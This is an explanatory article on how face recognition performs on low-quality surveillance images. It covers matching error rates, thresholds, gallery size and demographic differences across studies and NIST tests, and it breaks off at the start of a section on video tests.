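# Face recognition on poor-quality images: surveillance cameras, low resolution and the reliability of matches

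## How a face search works and how its errors are measured

Face recognition software estimates how similar the faces in two images are. Police use it to identify unknown people in video, border agencies to check that travellers match their passports, and some shops to spot people they have banned. In 2024 live cameras scanned 4.6 million faces in England and Wales, and police ran 252,798 searches with saved images, according to POST, the office that briefs the UK Parliament on science and technology. The software works best on clear, frontal photographs, but police often have lower-quality images. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, lists security cameras, phones, dashcams, video doorbells and social media as the typical sources of police images in *Police use of facial recognition* (2025).

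A search can go wrong in three places. The image may contain too little information about the face, the software may be set to return too many matches or too few, and the people who receive the result may conclude more from it than it supports. These errors are easy to confuse afterwards, so it helps to follow one search from start to finish.

### From picture to score

A face search compares a probe image, the picture of the unknown person, with a gallery of photographs of known people. Gallery photographs are mostly mugshots, passport pictures or driving-licence portraits, taken in decent light with the person facing the lens. The probe is whatever image a camera happened to capture, so its lighting and angle may be poor.

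A face search starts with a detector, a program that scans the frame and marks each region that looks like a face. If it marks nothing, the search ends. *UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026) matched compressed public videos of Brazilian politicians against their official election portraits, using a fairly standard set of steps. The faces its detector missed were concentrated among the most degraded frames. Any test that starts from faces already found will therefore make the software look somewhat more accurate than it is.

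The software then aligns the face. It locates a few landmarks, typically five, and rotates, scales and crops the picture so that the landmarks always fall in the same places. In the Brazilian set-up the result is a square of 112 by 112 pixels, whatever the size of the face in the original frame. The software enlarges a small face by blending neighbouring pixels to fill the gaps, which adds no information.

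A neural network then turns the aligned face into a list of numbers called an embedding, usually called a template in police documents. No single number stands for a feature such as the length of the nose or the colour of an eye. Developers train the network on very large sets of labelled photographs, adjusting it until lists for the same person point in nearly the same direction and lists for different people point in different directions. By the figures in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), a surveillance scene of about two million pixel values shrinks to 12,544 pixels at alignment and to 512 numbers at this step.

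"Direction" is meant literally. If *a* and *b* are two embeddings, the usual measure of likeness is their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products. The bottom line divides that sum by the lists' lengths. For example, the two-number lists (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) give 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, meaning they are very similar, while (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) give 0. The result, sometimes rescaled, is the similarity score.

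Each developer picks its own scale for the score, so a score of 0.6 does not mean that the software is 60% sure. Some British police systems use a threshold of 0.6 while another product on trial there uses 55, and neither number means anything outside its own system. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), note that low scores come both from different faces and from poor pictures of the same face. For that reason, developers do not build these programs to rule anyone out. A detective who searches with a blurred still and gets no strong match has learned very little about who is in the picture.

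### Three uses of the same score

In a one-to-one check, such as at a passport gate, the software tests a person's claimed identity by comparing two pictures and accepting the pair if the score reaches a threshold. In a one-to-many search, the software compares the probe with every face in a gallery, without a claimed identity to test.

A retrospective search uses a saved image after an event. The software ranks the gallery by score and returns the top of the ranking as a candidate list, often without applying a threshold. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the list contained 243 images in the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested. A person then looks through the candidates and may pick one as an investigative lead, meaning a possible identity that needs independent evidence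 before anyone acts on it.

Live face recognition compares passers-by, as cameras film them, with a watchlist, a gallery of people the police are seeking. There is no time to review a ranked list for every pedestrian, so the software alerts nearby officers only when a score passes the threshold.

| | One-to-one check | Live face recognition | Retrospective search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this the person on the document? | Is this passer-by on the watchlist? | Who might this be? |
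| Comparisons | One | Every watchlist photograph, for each face | The whole gallery, for one face |
| Threshold | High | High | Zero or low |
| Usual output | Accept | Nothing | A list of candidates |
| Human part | Staff step in after a refusal | An officer judges each alert | Someone reviews every search |

British police forces also use a phone app that lets an officer photograph a person at close range and search for the face. This is also a one-to-many search, but the picture is far better than one from a ceiling camera.

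### Two error rates and one threshold

Testers count two kinds of mistake, and they count them over different searches. The false positive identification rate, FPIR, concerns people who are not in the gallery:

FPIR = searches for people not in the gallery that return anyone at or above the threshold / all searches for people not in the gallery

The false negative identification rate, FNIR, concerns people who are in it:

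FNIR = searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them / all searches for people in the gallery

A search can fail to return the right person because their score is below the threshold or, where reviewers look only at the top few candidates, because they rank too low on the list. Grother and colleagues also count a search as a miss when the software found no face in the picture or crashed. Many reports instead give the hit rate, also called the true positive identification rate, which is 1 minus FNIR.

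When a system returns a candidate list of fixed length with no threshold, the FPIR is 100%, since every search for a person outside the gallery still returns a full list of wrong faces. An investigator cannot tell from the list alone that this has happened, because nobody searching surveillance footage knows in advance whether the person is in the gallery, as Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) stress in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*.

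When a tester runs thousands of searches and records the best score from each, searches for people in the gallery mostly produce high scores, and searches for strangers mostly produce lower ones. The two groups of scores overlap because a bad or old picture of the right person can score below a good lookalike. A threshold is the minimum score that counts as a possible match. Raising it excludes more strangers but also more of the people the search was meant to find, and lowering it does the reverse.

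The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) uses video from the summer of 2022 in which 401 volunteers walked past live police cameras in London and Cardiff, nearly 4,000 times in all. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, ran the video twice against about 180,000 custody photographs, once with the volunteers' own portraits added, to count hits, and once without them, to count false alerts.

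| Threshold | Volunteers found | Missed (FNIR) | FPIR | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 6.2% | 1.20% | 48 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0.52% | 21 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 10.7% | 0.17% | 7 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 13.3% | 0.05% | 2 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 16.9% | 0.00% | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 roughly doubles the misses and cuts the false alerts from 48 to two. That looks like a good trade-off for a street camera, but the test days were sunny and the last rows of the table are based on only a few events.

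An agency chooses its threshold partly by how many alerts its staff can review. Grother and colleagues give the example of a passport office with 10,000 applications a day and enough reviewers for ten cases an hour. It can handle 240 alerts a day, so it picks the threshold at which the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 2.4%.

The agency also has to choose a threshold before it sees the images. Poor images lower the scores of correct matches, so a threshold that suits clear photographs is too strict for blurred ones. In the harshest conditions Pangelinan and colleagues tested, searches using a threshold tuned on clear mugshots recognised fewer than 2% of the people who were in the gallery. With a lower threshold, the search finds more of these people but also returns more false matches.

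### Why the size of the gallery matters

Let f be the false match rate, the chance that one comparison between two different people reaches the threshold. The chance that this comparison comes out correctly is 1 − f. A stranger passes through a gallery of N faces without a false match only if all N comparisons come out correctly, and if they are independent of one another the chance of that is (1 − f) multiplied by itself N times. So

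FPIR ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^N

If f is one in a million, the FPIR is about 0.1% with 1,000 faces in the gallery, 1% with 10,000, 9.5% with 100,000 and 63% with a million. As long as N × f is small, the FPIR is close to N × f, so a gallery ten times larger produces about ten times as many false positives. At a million faces, the average is one false match per search, but some searches return several and 37% return none, which is why the FPIR is 63%. The UK's Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, and with the same f, a search of a gallery that size would be practically certain to return a false match.

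The calculation can also start from a target FPIR. Holding the FPIR at 0.1% in a gallery of 16.5 million requires an f of about one in 16.5 billion. The Cambridge computer scientist Daugman makes the same point in *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification*, using a weaker matcher that errs once in a thousand comparisons. That error rate would be tolerable at a door where people state their names, but it gives a false match in 18% of searches of a database of 200 people and in 86% of searches of a database of 2,000.

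The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent and that f is the same for all of them. Neither is quite true.

The N comparisons in a search are not independent, because they share one probe and some faces produce false matches more often than others. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, three people accounted for all seven false alerts at threshold 55. This clustering makes the true FPIR lower than the formula gives for the same average f, because the errors are concentrated in fewer searches, but the risk falls more heavily on those people.

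The rate f also varies with who is being compared. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives a version of the formula that uses a separate f for each pairing of groups, defined by sex, age and country of birth, and adds up the contributions. A person's risk of a false match then depends on how many people of similar appearance are in the gallery and how often the software confuses them with that person. This is one cause of demographic differentials, which are differences in error rates between groups. Some products adjust their scores so that the FPIR stays level as the gallery grows, and the formula fails for them.

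A search without a threshold always returns candidates, so its false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100% whatever the size of the gallery. A larger gallery instead makes the false candidates more convincing, because the closest match among a million strangers looks more like the probe than the closest among a thousand. Argueta and colleagues report that US systems now search from tens of millions to more than 70 billion images. At that scale, a reviewer looking for a man who is not in the gallery should expect to see someone who looks very much like him.

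### Rare faces in a large crowd

Live scanning also has an arithmetic problem that perfect cameras would not solve. Suppose 100,000 people walk past in a day and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The system finds 80% of wanted people and has a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.1%, the upper limit that the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) suggests for most deployments in England and Wales.

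The system flags 16 of the 20 wanted people and 0.1% of the other 99,980, which is about 100 people. Only 16 of the roughly 116 alerts, or 14%, are correct. About six in seven alerts are therefore wrong, even though the system wrongly flags only one in a thousand people who are not wanted. Detecting all 20 wanted people would hardly help, because about 100 false alerts would remain. Cutting the FPIR from 0.1% to 0.01% would reduce the false alerts to about ten.

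Real deployments can do much better than the example. In 2024–25 the Metropolitan Police in London had 2,077 alerts and classed 2,067 of them as true. POST gives the false positive rate as 0.0003%, which would produce an expected 0.3 false alerts in the crowd above. The example shows what the guidance permits, while the London figure shows what is possible with a strict threshold, a modest watchlist and chosen camera positions. Under the definitions in the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), however, an alert is true when someone determines that the two pictures show the same person, and only a "confirmed" true alert requires officers to have spoken to that person. The number of alerts also doesn't show how many wanted people the system missed.

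The same reasoning applies to saved images. If half of a force's searches are for people who have never been in its gallery, half of its candidate lists contain only other people.

### How an everyday picture falls short

Poor-quality images most often have too few pixels on the face. The usual measure of a face's size in an image is the interpupillary distance, the number of pixels between the pupils. Immigration Enforcement's *IE Facial Recognition Policy Document*, the rulebook for a Home Office unit that looks for people under deportation orders, states that current live systems need 50 to 100 pixels and that a two-megapixel camera can cover three or four people side by side. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Such a camera is typically 1,920 pixels wide and adult pupils are about 63 millimetres apart, so a view 2.4 metres across puts 50 pixels between the eyes. A view ten metres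 across, which is closer to the width of a shop floor, leaves 12. Each pixel records the average light from one patch of the scene, so when a patch is as wide as an eyelid, the image can't show the eyelid's shape.

Blur spreads the light from one point of the face over several pixels. Poor focus spreads it evenly in all directions, while motion spreads it along a line. Someone crossing the view at 1.4 metres a second moves 28 millimetres while a shutter is open for a fiftieth of a second, almost half the distance between the eyes. Walking towards the camera causes far less motion blur.

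In low light the sensor collects fewer photons, and their number varies randomly from pixel to pixel. The typical variation is 1% with 10,000 photons and 10% with 100. It appears in the image as grain, or sensor noise. Cameras can compensate, but a longer exposure increases motion blur, a wider lens opening keeps less of the scene's depth in focus, and amplifying the signal also amplifies the grain. Strong sunlight also degrades images by leaving half the face in shadow or turning the bright half pure white.

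The recorder then compresses the video to save space. Common formats cut each frame into small blocks, discard the faint, fine detail inside them and store most frames only as changes from neighbouring frames. The loss may be invisible on a large face, but a small face consists mostly of such detail. Exporting a clip or sending it through a messaging app can compress it again.

A camera mounted three metres up on a ceiling or pole looks down at about 35 degrees on a face that is two metres away and 1.6 metres above the ground. The brow begins to hide the eyes, the face looks shorter, and the top of the head takes up more of the picture. Alignment can turn and stretch the image but cannot add parts of the face that the camera did not record. At ten metres the angle falls to about eight degrees, but the face has only a quarter as many pixels between the eyes. This is why Immigration Enforcement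 wants its cameras much lower than ordinary security cameras.

Masks, sunglasses, scarves, caps and other people's heads hide part of the face. The network still returns all 512 numbers, but it computes them partly from whatever covers the face.

Grother (2021), in *Why Measure Quality*, sorts such faults by their remedy. Those caused by the equipment and its surroundings, such as a high camera or too much compression, persist until someone changes the system. Those caused by the subject's behaviour, such as a turned head or closed eyes, are easy to fix at a photo desk, where the software can reject the picture and the clerk can take another. A detective with a still from a burglary can't change the system or retake the picture, but if the still comes from video, the detective can search the other frames for one in which the burglar glanced up.

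## What blur and low resolution do to a match: two laboratory experiments

Surveillance footage is hard to use for measuring errors because the identities of most people in it are uncertain. Researchers usually take clear photographs of known people instead, damage copies by measured amounts and search with the copies. Two university teams did this and reached results that look contradictory, mostly because they counted different things as errors. Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, found that blur and low resolution make false identifications more common. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, found that false positives are most common when the image has hardly any damage.

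### Blurred mugshots

The 2023 team, from the University of Notre Dame and the Florida Institute of Technology, used MORPH, a research collection of mugshots whose labels for sex, race and age come from public records. Their version has 127,317 images of 26,400 people: 8,839 Black men, 8,835 white men, 5,928 Black women and 2,798 white women. The team used each person's most recent picture as the probe image and put the older ones in the gallery.

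The team ran three freely available programs, ArcFace, MagFace and AdaFace, which all compare embeddings by cosine similarity. They differ mainly in their training formulas, and those for MagFace and AdaFace take image quality into account.

For each probe the team kept two similarity scores. The mated score is the highest score with another picture of the same person, and the non-mated score is the highest score with a picture of anyone else. If the non-mated score is higher, a stranger ranks first. The team calls the share of such probes the false positive identification rate, but it differs from the FPIR defined earlier because there is no threshold and almost everyone searched for is in the gallery, so "top-rank error" is a clearer name.

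With clear mugshots, top-rank errors are too rare to compare between groups. The team therefore measured how far apart the two sets of scores lie, using a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = |μₘ − μₙ| / √((σₘ² + σₙ²) / 2)

Here μₘ and μₙ are the averages of the mated and non-mated scores, and σₘ and σₙ are their standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores spread around those averages. If the averages are 0.75 and 0.35 and both standard deviations are 0.05, d′ is 0.40 / 0.05 = 8. If blur lowers the mated average to 0.55, d′ falls to 4. A larger d′ means fewer errors, other things being equal.

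A larger gallery is more likely to contain a close lookalike, so the team repeated the comparison with 2,797 people in each group and one gallery picture per person. The last three columns come from those searches.

| d′ on clear mugshots | ArcFace, one-to-one | ArcFace, search | AdaFace, search | MagFace, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 9.94 | 9.55 | 8.98 | 9.10 |
| White men | 9.21 | 8.43 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
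| White women | 8.35 | 6.84 | 6.40 | 6.17 |
| Black women | 8.40 | 6.82 | 6.41 | 5.95 |

Black men have the best-separated scores with every program, and both groups of women have much worse separation than either group of men.

The d′ measure assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but errors come from the extremes, which are the worst scores for the right person and the best scores for strangers. The team therefore also took the score that only one in a thousand mated scores falls below and subtracted the score that only one in a thousand non-mated scores exceeds. With ArcFace and equal groups, this gap was 0.060 for Black men and 0.059 for white men, so the men's difference in d′ disappeared at the extremes. The gap was 0.018 for white women and −0.044 for Black women, where a negative value means that the extremes overlap. With AdaFace and MagFace, however, white women did slightly worse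 than Black women on this measure, so the disadvantage of women is much more consistent than any ordering by race.

The team then degraded the probes and left the gallery clear. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and a larger σ widens the area averaged. The team used σ from 1 to 5. To imitate a small face, they shrank the 224-by-224 probes to 84, 56, 42 or 28 pixels across, then resized them to the 112 pixels that the programs take as input.

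Blur and low resolution had the same effect. Strangers' scores barely changed, while the right person's scores fell towards them. Mild damage caused few errors because the two sets of scores were still well apart. Past a certain point they overlapped and errors rose steeply, which is when the team says one-to-many search "breaks". With ArcFace, more than 1% of searches for women ranked a stranger first at a blur of σ = 5, and more than 10% did so at 28 by 28 pixels. At these levels of damage, the gap between men and women was much larger than the gap between Black and white people. AdaFace and MagFace broke in the same way, even though their training formulas take poor images into account.

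Pangelinan and colleagues put the distance between the pupils of an 18-pixel face at about six pixels, so a 28-pixel face has about nine. That is a little less than the 12 pixels from a camera whose view is ten metres wide. The experiment also made the software's task easier by supplying faces that were already found and aligned. A real detector might have missed the smallest ones.

### Damaged synthetic faces

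Cuellar and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania generated 50,000 artificial faces instead of using photographs of real people. They used StyleGAN3, a neural network trained on 70,000 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr to produce realistic portraits. Another program, FairFace, estimated the sex, race and age of each face. The team had about 44,000 faces left after dropping those that looked younger than ten and sorting the rest into white, Black and Asian.

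Each run used a gallery of 167 faces, drawn in proportions close to those of the US population, and 167 probe images to search it. Of the probes, 83 showed someone in the gallery and 84 did not. The 95% confidence intervals come from the variation across 256 runs.

They tested five kinds of damage, one at a time:

- Contrast: they multiplied every pixel value by a factor between 0.25 and 4.
- Brightness: they added up to 100 to every pixel value, on a scale that ends at 255.
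- Motion blur: they smeared the picture sideways by up to 100 pixels.
- Pose: they turned the head by changing the code from which the generator draws the face.
- Resolution: they shrank the picture to as little as 1% of its width and enlarged it again.

The brightness test only makes pictures brighter. The low-contrast setting comes closest to producing a dark picture, because multiplying every pixel by 0.25 also darkens the image. None of the tests adds the grain that a real camera produces at night.

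The matching software was again ArcFace, run through an open-source package called DeepFace. It returned every gallery face that reached the threshold its developers recommend, or no one if none did. The team also set it to compute an embedding even when its detector found no face, so the worst pictures stayed in the test.

The false positive rate peaked when images had little or no damage and fell as most kinds of damage increased, although low contrast and high brightness could also produce many false positives. According to the team, damage removes chance resemblances as well as real ones, so fewer strangers reach the threshold. Misses rose with damage, most steeply for blur and low resolution, and the highest miss rate was about 20 times the highest false positive rate.

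False positives were most common among Black people, particularly Black women, and often least common among white men. These gaps narrowed as image quality worsened. Asian and Black women had the most misses, and those gaps widened as quality worsened. The paper plots these results without a table of values, so the order of the groups is clearer than the size of the differences.

### How one blurred face produces both results

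In an invented example with a match threshold of 0.45, a clear photograph of a man scores 0.70 with his own mugshot and 0.33 with the closest stranger in the gallery. A blurred still of the same man scores 0.28 with his mugshot and 0.31 with the stranger.

| | Clear probe | Blurred probe | Blurred probe, man not in the gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with threshold 0.45 | Returns the right man | Returns nobody | Returns nobody |
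| Candidate list without a threshold | Right man first | Stranger first | Stranger first |

With the same image, software and scores, the blurred search would count as a miss, with no false positive, under the Pennsylvania method and as a false identification under the Notre Dame method.

No threshold, however low, returns the right man alone, because the stranger scores higher. At 0.30 the search returns only the stranger, and at 0.25 it returns both men, with the stranger first. So blur tends to make a system with a strict threshold return no match and to make a candidate list wrong.

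Pangelinan and colleagues measured both effects on the same pictures. Their probes were MORPH photographs of 2,123 Black men, and they searched with and without each man's older photographs in the gallery. They compared a fixed threshold, tuned once on clear images, with a threshold retuned for each kind of damage so that the two error rates were equal. The table gives the share of searches that returned someone, for a gallery with two photographs of each man. For men not in the gallery, that share is the FPIR.

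| Probe | Fixed threshold 0.495: man in gallery | Fixed: man not in gallery | Retuned threshold | Retuned: man in gallery | Retuned: man not in gallery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.495 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Blur, σ = 4 | 33.0% | 0% | 0.368 | 91.1% | 9.0% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | 33.0% | 0% | 0.373 | 89.5% | 10.8% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | 0.9% | 0% | 0.322 | 64.4% | 34.9% |

With the fixed threshold, as in the Pennsylvania experiment, false positives disappear as the image gets worse, but so do nearly all the correct matches. Retuning the threshold lets many searches return a face again, but at 14 pixels more than a third of the searches for men outside the gallery return one too. When the man is in the gallery, the face returned at that size is the right one in only 66% to 84% of the accepted searches, depending on the gallery. These results are the best case for a threshold,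 because the researchers knew how damaged each picture was and which men were in the gallery, and a police force knows neither.

The same paper tested a partial solution, which was to run ten copies of AdaFace that differed only in their random starting values and accept a result only when all ten ranked the same man first. At 14 pixels, this rule accepted 28% to 46% of searches for men in the gallery and rejected at least 97% of searches for men who were not in it. At least 97% of the accepted matches were correct. A face with five pixels between the eyes therefore still contains some identity information, and agreement between programs can show when the software has detected it.

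A related test looks at the top candidate's other photographs. If the candidate is the person in the probe, those photographs should also rank near the top, whereas a chance lookalike's should be scattered down the list. In *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on those ranks to judge whether the person was in the gallery. For Black men in MORPH, using AdaFace, it was right 97.7% of the time with clear probes and 93.3% with 28-pixel probes. A strict score threshold was right 71% to 72% of the time. The method depends on a good matcher. With FaceNet, an older program, accuracy on 28-pixel probes was between 50% and 54%, close to chance.

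Both methods come from tests on galleries of thousands of people. In a gallery of millions, ten programs could well agree on the same wrong person, and nobody has tested how often that happens.

### Problems with the Pennsylvania claims

A gallery of 167 is tiny, and larger ones contain better lookalikes, as several studies in the review by Argueta and colleagues confirm. If the software returned someone in 0.1% of searches for people outside the gallery of 167, that would correspond to one false match in about 167,000 comparisons. By the formula for gallery size, the same software would return someone in about 45% of such searches in a gallery of 100,000. The paper's remark that false positives are rarer than misses therefore holds for its own gallery but may not hold for a police database.

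The problem is worse for small demographic groups, because the closest stranger usually belongs to the same group as the person in the probe. If the gallery follows the census shares that the paper cites, it holds roughly a dozen Black women, so a probe of a Black woman has only about that many likely lookalikes.

The test of misses starts out too easy. A StyleGAN3 face has no second photograph taken on another day, so the probe is a damaged copy of the gallery picture, and with no damage the two are practically identical. MORPH probes differ from their gallery pictures in age, hair and lighting even before they are blurred. However, forcing the software to process faces it can't detect raises the error rates, and the authors think their figures understate real performance for that reason. Nobody knows which effect is bigger.

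The generated faces could also distort the comparison between groups. Only about 5% of them came out as Black, because the generator had learned from photos people posted on Flickr. If it draws Black faces with less variety than white ones, they will resemble each other more, and the resulting errors will be wrongly attributed to the matcher. The authors concede that the generator could produce a narrow type of face. The race labels are also a program's guesses, which the study assumes are correct, and there are no real people to check them against.

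The opening of the discussion section does not match the results either. It states that false positives and misses both increase with degradation, but the curves show misses increasing and false positives mostly falling. A later passage in the same section is consistent with the curves, cautioning that false positives are most likely when the picture looks ideal.

The authors also argue that face recognition remains much more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, even in the worst conditions and for the worst-affected groups. They support this with three pairs of error rates.

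| Method | Misses | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Firearm examination | 0.37% | 1.01% |
| Fingerprint examination | 7.5% | 0.1% |
| Face recognition software | 0.06% | 0.0001% |

The face figures come from NIST's one-to-one tests on good photographs, while the fingerprint figures come from examiners working with latent prints, the kind people leave at crime scenes. The comparison therefore sets face recognition at its best against fingerprint work under realistic conditions.

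A search also makes many comparisons, each with a chance of a false match. At one false match per million comparisons, the software loses its lead over fingerprints at 1,000 people and over firearms at about 10,000, by the formula for gallery size. At 14 pixels, the fixed threshold used by Pangelinan and colleagues also missed about 99% of the men who were in the gallery, against 7.5% for the fingerprint examiners. The claimed lead over fingerprints and firearms may hold for one-to-one checks of good photographs, but it is of very little use to a court assessing a blurred still.

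### Why one study finds a sex gap and another a race gap

The two experiments also seem to disagree about which groups the errors affect most. The Notre Dame results point mainly to women, whatever their race, while the Pennsylvania results point to Black people, especially Black women. The way of counting again explains much of the difference.

Earlier studies found that Black men tend to score higher than white men both when compared with strangers and when compared with other photographs of themselves. Under one shared threshold, the higher scores with strangers cause more false matches. In a ranking, the higher scores with their own photographs offset this, because only the difference between the two scores counts. Bhatta and colleagues found the same pattern on clear MORPH images. White men had the lowest false match rate under a fixed threshold, followed by Black men, white women and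 Black women, but Black men had the best separation of scores.

Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) tested this on real photographs in *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*. The team, at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, ran one-to-one comparisons on a collection with four labelled groups and kept the threshold fixed while shrinking the faces. These are the false match rates of the network they had trained only on clear pictures.

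| Face size | African | Indian | Asian | Caucasian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.74% | 0.37% | 0.27% | 0.07% |
| 56 pixels | 0.77% | 0.23% | 0.43% | 0.03% |
| 28 pixels | 0.33% | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.00% |

False matches were rarer at 28 pixels than at the original size in every group. This result, which comes from real faces, agrees with the Pennsylvania curves. The gap between groups shrank in percentage points but did not close, and African faces had the highest false match rate at every size. Training the network on shrunken faces raised its average accuracy but did not consistently narrow the gap. At 14 and 7 pixels the software missed more than 90% of true pairs, and the researchers stopped comparing groups because the threshold was no longer informative.

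Which group is more affected depends on how an agency searches. A strict threshold on poor images produces few false matches, but they fall disproportionately on Black people. When an agency uses a candidate list instead, many more wrong faces appear at the top, and the disadvantage for women is larger than the one for Black people. Neither experiment can predict how many innocent people in each group will appear in real searches. The Notre Dame team points out that this depends on how often police search for people from each group who are not in the gallery.

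### Combined defects and real cameras

The results so far each involve one kind of damage, but a real surveillance image usually has several. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, tested pairs of defects on 15,088 controlled photographs of white men and women. They used a phone app to add dark glasses to every picture, and chose a level of blur (σ = 4.6) and a low resolution (37 pixels) that each reduced accuracy about as much as the glasses did.

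Their yardstick was again d′, but they used it to measure how far the damage shifted the mated scores from their original position, so here a larger number is worse. For men, with ArcFace:

| Damage to the probe | Shift in mated scores (d′) |
|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 2.83 |
| Blur | 2.77 |
| Low resolution | 2.75 |
| Sunglasses and blur | 5.14 |
| Sunglasses and low resolution | 4.60 |

Two defects together lowered match scores nearly twice as much as one. Search accuracy holds up until the scores of true matches and non-matches overlap, then drops quickly, so two moderate defects can make a search fail when either alone would not. The synthetic glasses probably understate the problem, because in a separate check real sunglasses lowered scores more than the app's did.

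Sunglasses also show that how good a picture looks to a person is a poor guide to how well software will recognise the face. A sharp picture of someone in dark glasses looks fine, yet the software handles it about as badly as a strongly blurred one. Conversely, *TransFIRA+* (2026) reports that many frames in BRIAR, a US research collection of long-range surveillance video with 615 people in its test set, look badly degraded but are still recognisable to modern programs.

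Artificially degraded images are an unreliable substitute for such footage. Luevano and colleagues trained a small network on shrunken faces to improve its accuracy at low resolution. Training at 28 pixels gave the best results on artificially shrunken test pictures. They then tested the network on TinyFace, a collection of faces that were small when the camera captured them, with a gallery of about 157,000 images. The version trained at 28 pixels ranked the right person first in 57.2% of searches, compared with 59.7% for the same network without training on shrunken faces. Training at 56 pixels gave 61.4%, and a larger network reached 71.1%.

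The researchers think the main reason is that shrinking a picture does not reproduce the blur, noise and compression of a real camera. Programs also have more trouble locating the eyes and mouth on a face that was small when captured than on one shrunk afterwards. So the Notre Dame result of "over 10% at 28 pixels" should not serve as a cut-off for camera images. It shows the pattern of failure, but the point where failure starts will differ between cameras and between programs.

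*GaitFace* (2026) reports that the best surveillance collections, including BRIAR, are closed to many researchers. It introduces a new set of long-distance face video, recorded at natively low resolution and modelled on a border crossing. The set pairs the video with good enrolment pictures of the same people, which are needed to test police-style searches.

A face recognition network returns an embedding for any picture, even one with no usable face, and that embedding can end up close to those of many different people. Neither of the main experiments could show this danger, because their galleries contained only clear pictures. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) found it while checking whether people in a standard test collection also appeared in the data used to train face recognition programs. Of the suspected overlaps, 34.5% pointed to a training picture with no discernible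 face, such as a blank crop or an extreme blur, although such pictures made up only 3.3% of the comparison set. Thirty training records accounted for 184 of the suspected overlaps.

A gallery that contains such pictures could return the same few records for many unrelated probes. Pangelinan, King and Bowyer have since tested searches in which both the probe and the gallery images are of poor quality, in a paper at CVF's *5th Workshop on Image/Video/Audio Quality Assessment in Computer Vision* (2026). According to its title, the paper found decreasing accuracy and increasing demographic disparities.

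## Government tests on video: NIST's Face in Video Evaluation

Police forces and vendors who call face recognition accurate usually rely on figures from NIST. Developers send NIST compiled software, and NIST runs it on images that no developer has seen. The best-known figures come from portraits, but NIST has also tested software on video of people walking past cameras without posing. The video tests avoid a weakness of the laboratory experiments because real cameras produced the poor images, and NIST still knew who the people in them were.

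### Why the best-known figures are so good

In NIST's one-to-many test, programs search galleries of up to 12 million people. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes the main collection as 26.6 million "reasonably well controlled" photographs of 12.3 million people. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes the low error rates to mugshots of mostly excellent quality, taken by an attendant with the person's cooperation. NIST (2021) reports that it later removed side views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs on the wall behind the person, and that every program's miss rate fell. A working police gallery may well still contain such pictures.

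The Japanese company NEC had the best result on these mugshots in April 2025, missing 0.07% of people in a gallery of 12 million, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. In August 2026 the French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had placed first in every mugshot category. It also reported over 40% fewer errors in the visa and border category than its 2025 entry made.

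The test also includes harder pictures. In the 2019 edition, Grother and colleagues used 200,000 side views, 3.2 million webcam pictures and 2.5 million press and amateur photographs. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, Klare (2025) reports that several programs now rank the right person first in about 95% of searches that use a side view to find a frontal photograph in a gallery of 1.6 million. Klare works for ROC, a company that sells face recognition, but took the figures from NIST's public tables.

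Klare also compared the ten best recent programs with the ten best that were more than three years old, using one-to-one checks. Error rates had hardly changed on mugshots, but had fallen about 1.3-fold on pictures from border kiosks, 1.5-fold on visa photographs and more than threefold on heads turned over 45 degrees. ROC's own newest version also improved unevenly, making 66.6% fewer errors than its predecessor in searches with full side views but only 6.9% fewer in kiosk comparisons, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025).

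Mugshot results have stopped improving partly because the remaining errors have little to do with the picture. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, lists as causes twins, siblings and people whose photographs are in the database under two identities. Twins and other multiple births made up 3.2% of US births in 2022, so a gallery of millions would probably include many of them.

NIST (2019) reported that even with good portraits, for at least 5% of images the right person often ranks first but with a score too low to tell a true match from a false one.

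### The first video test

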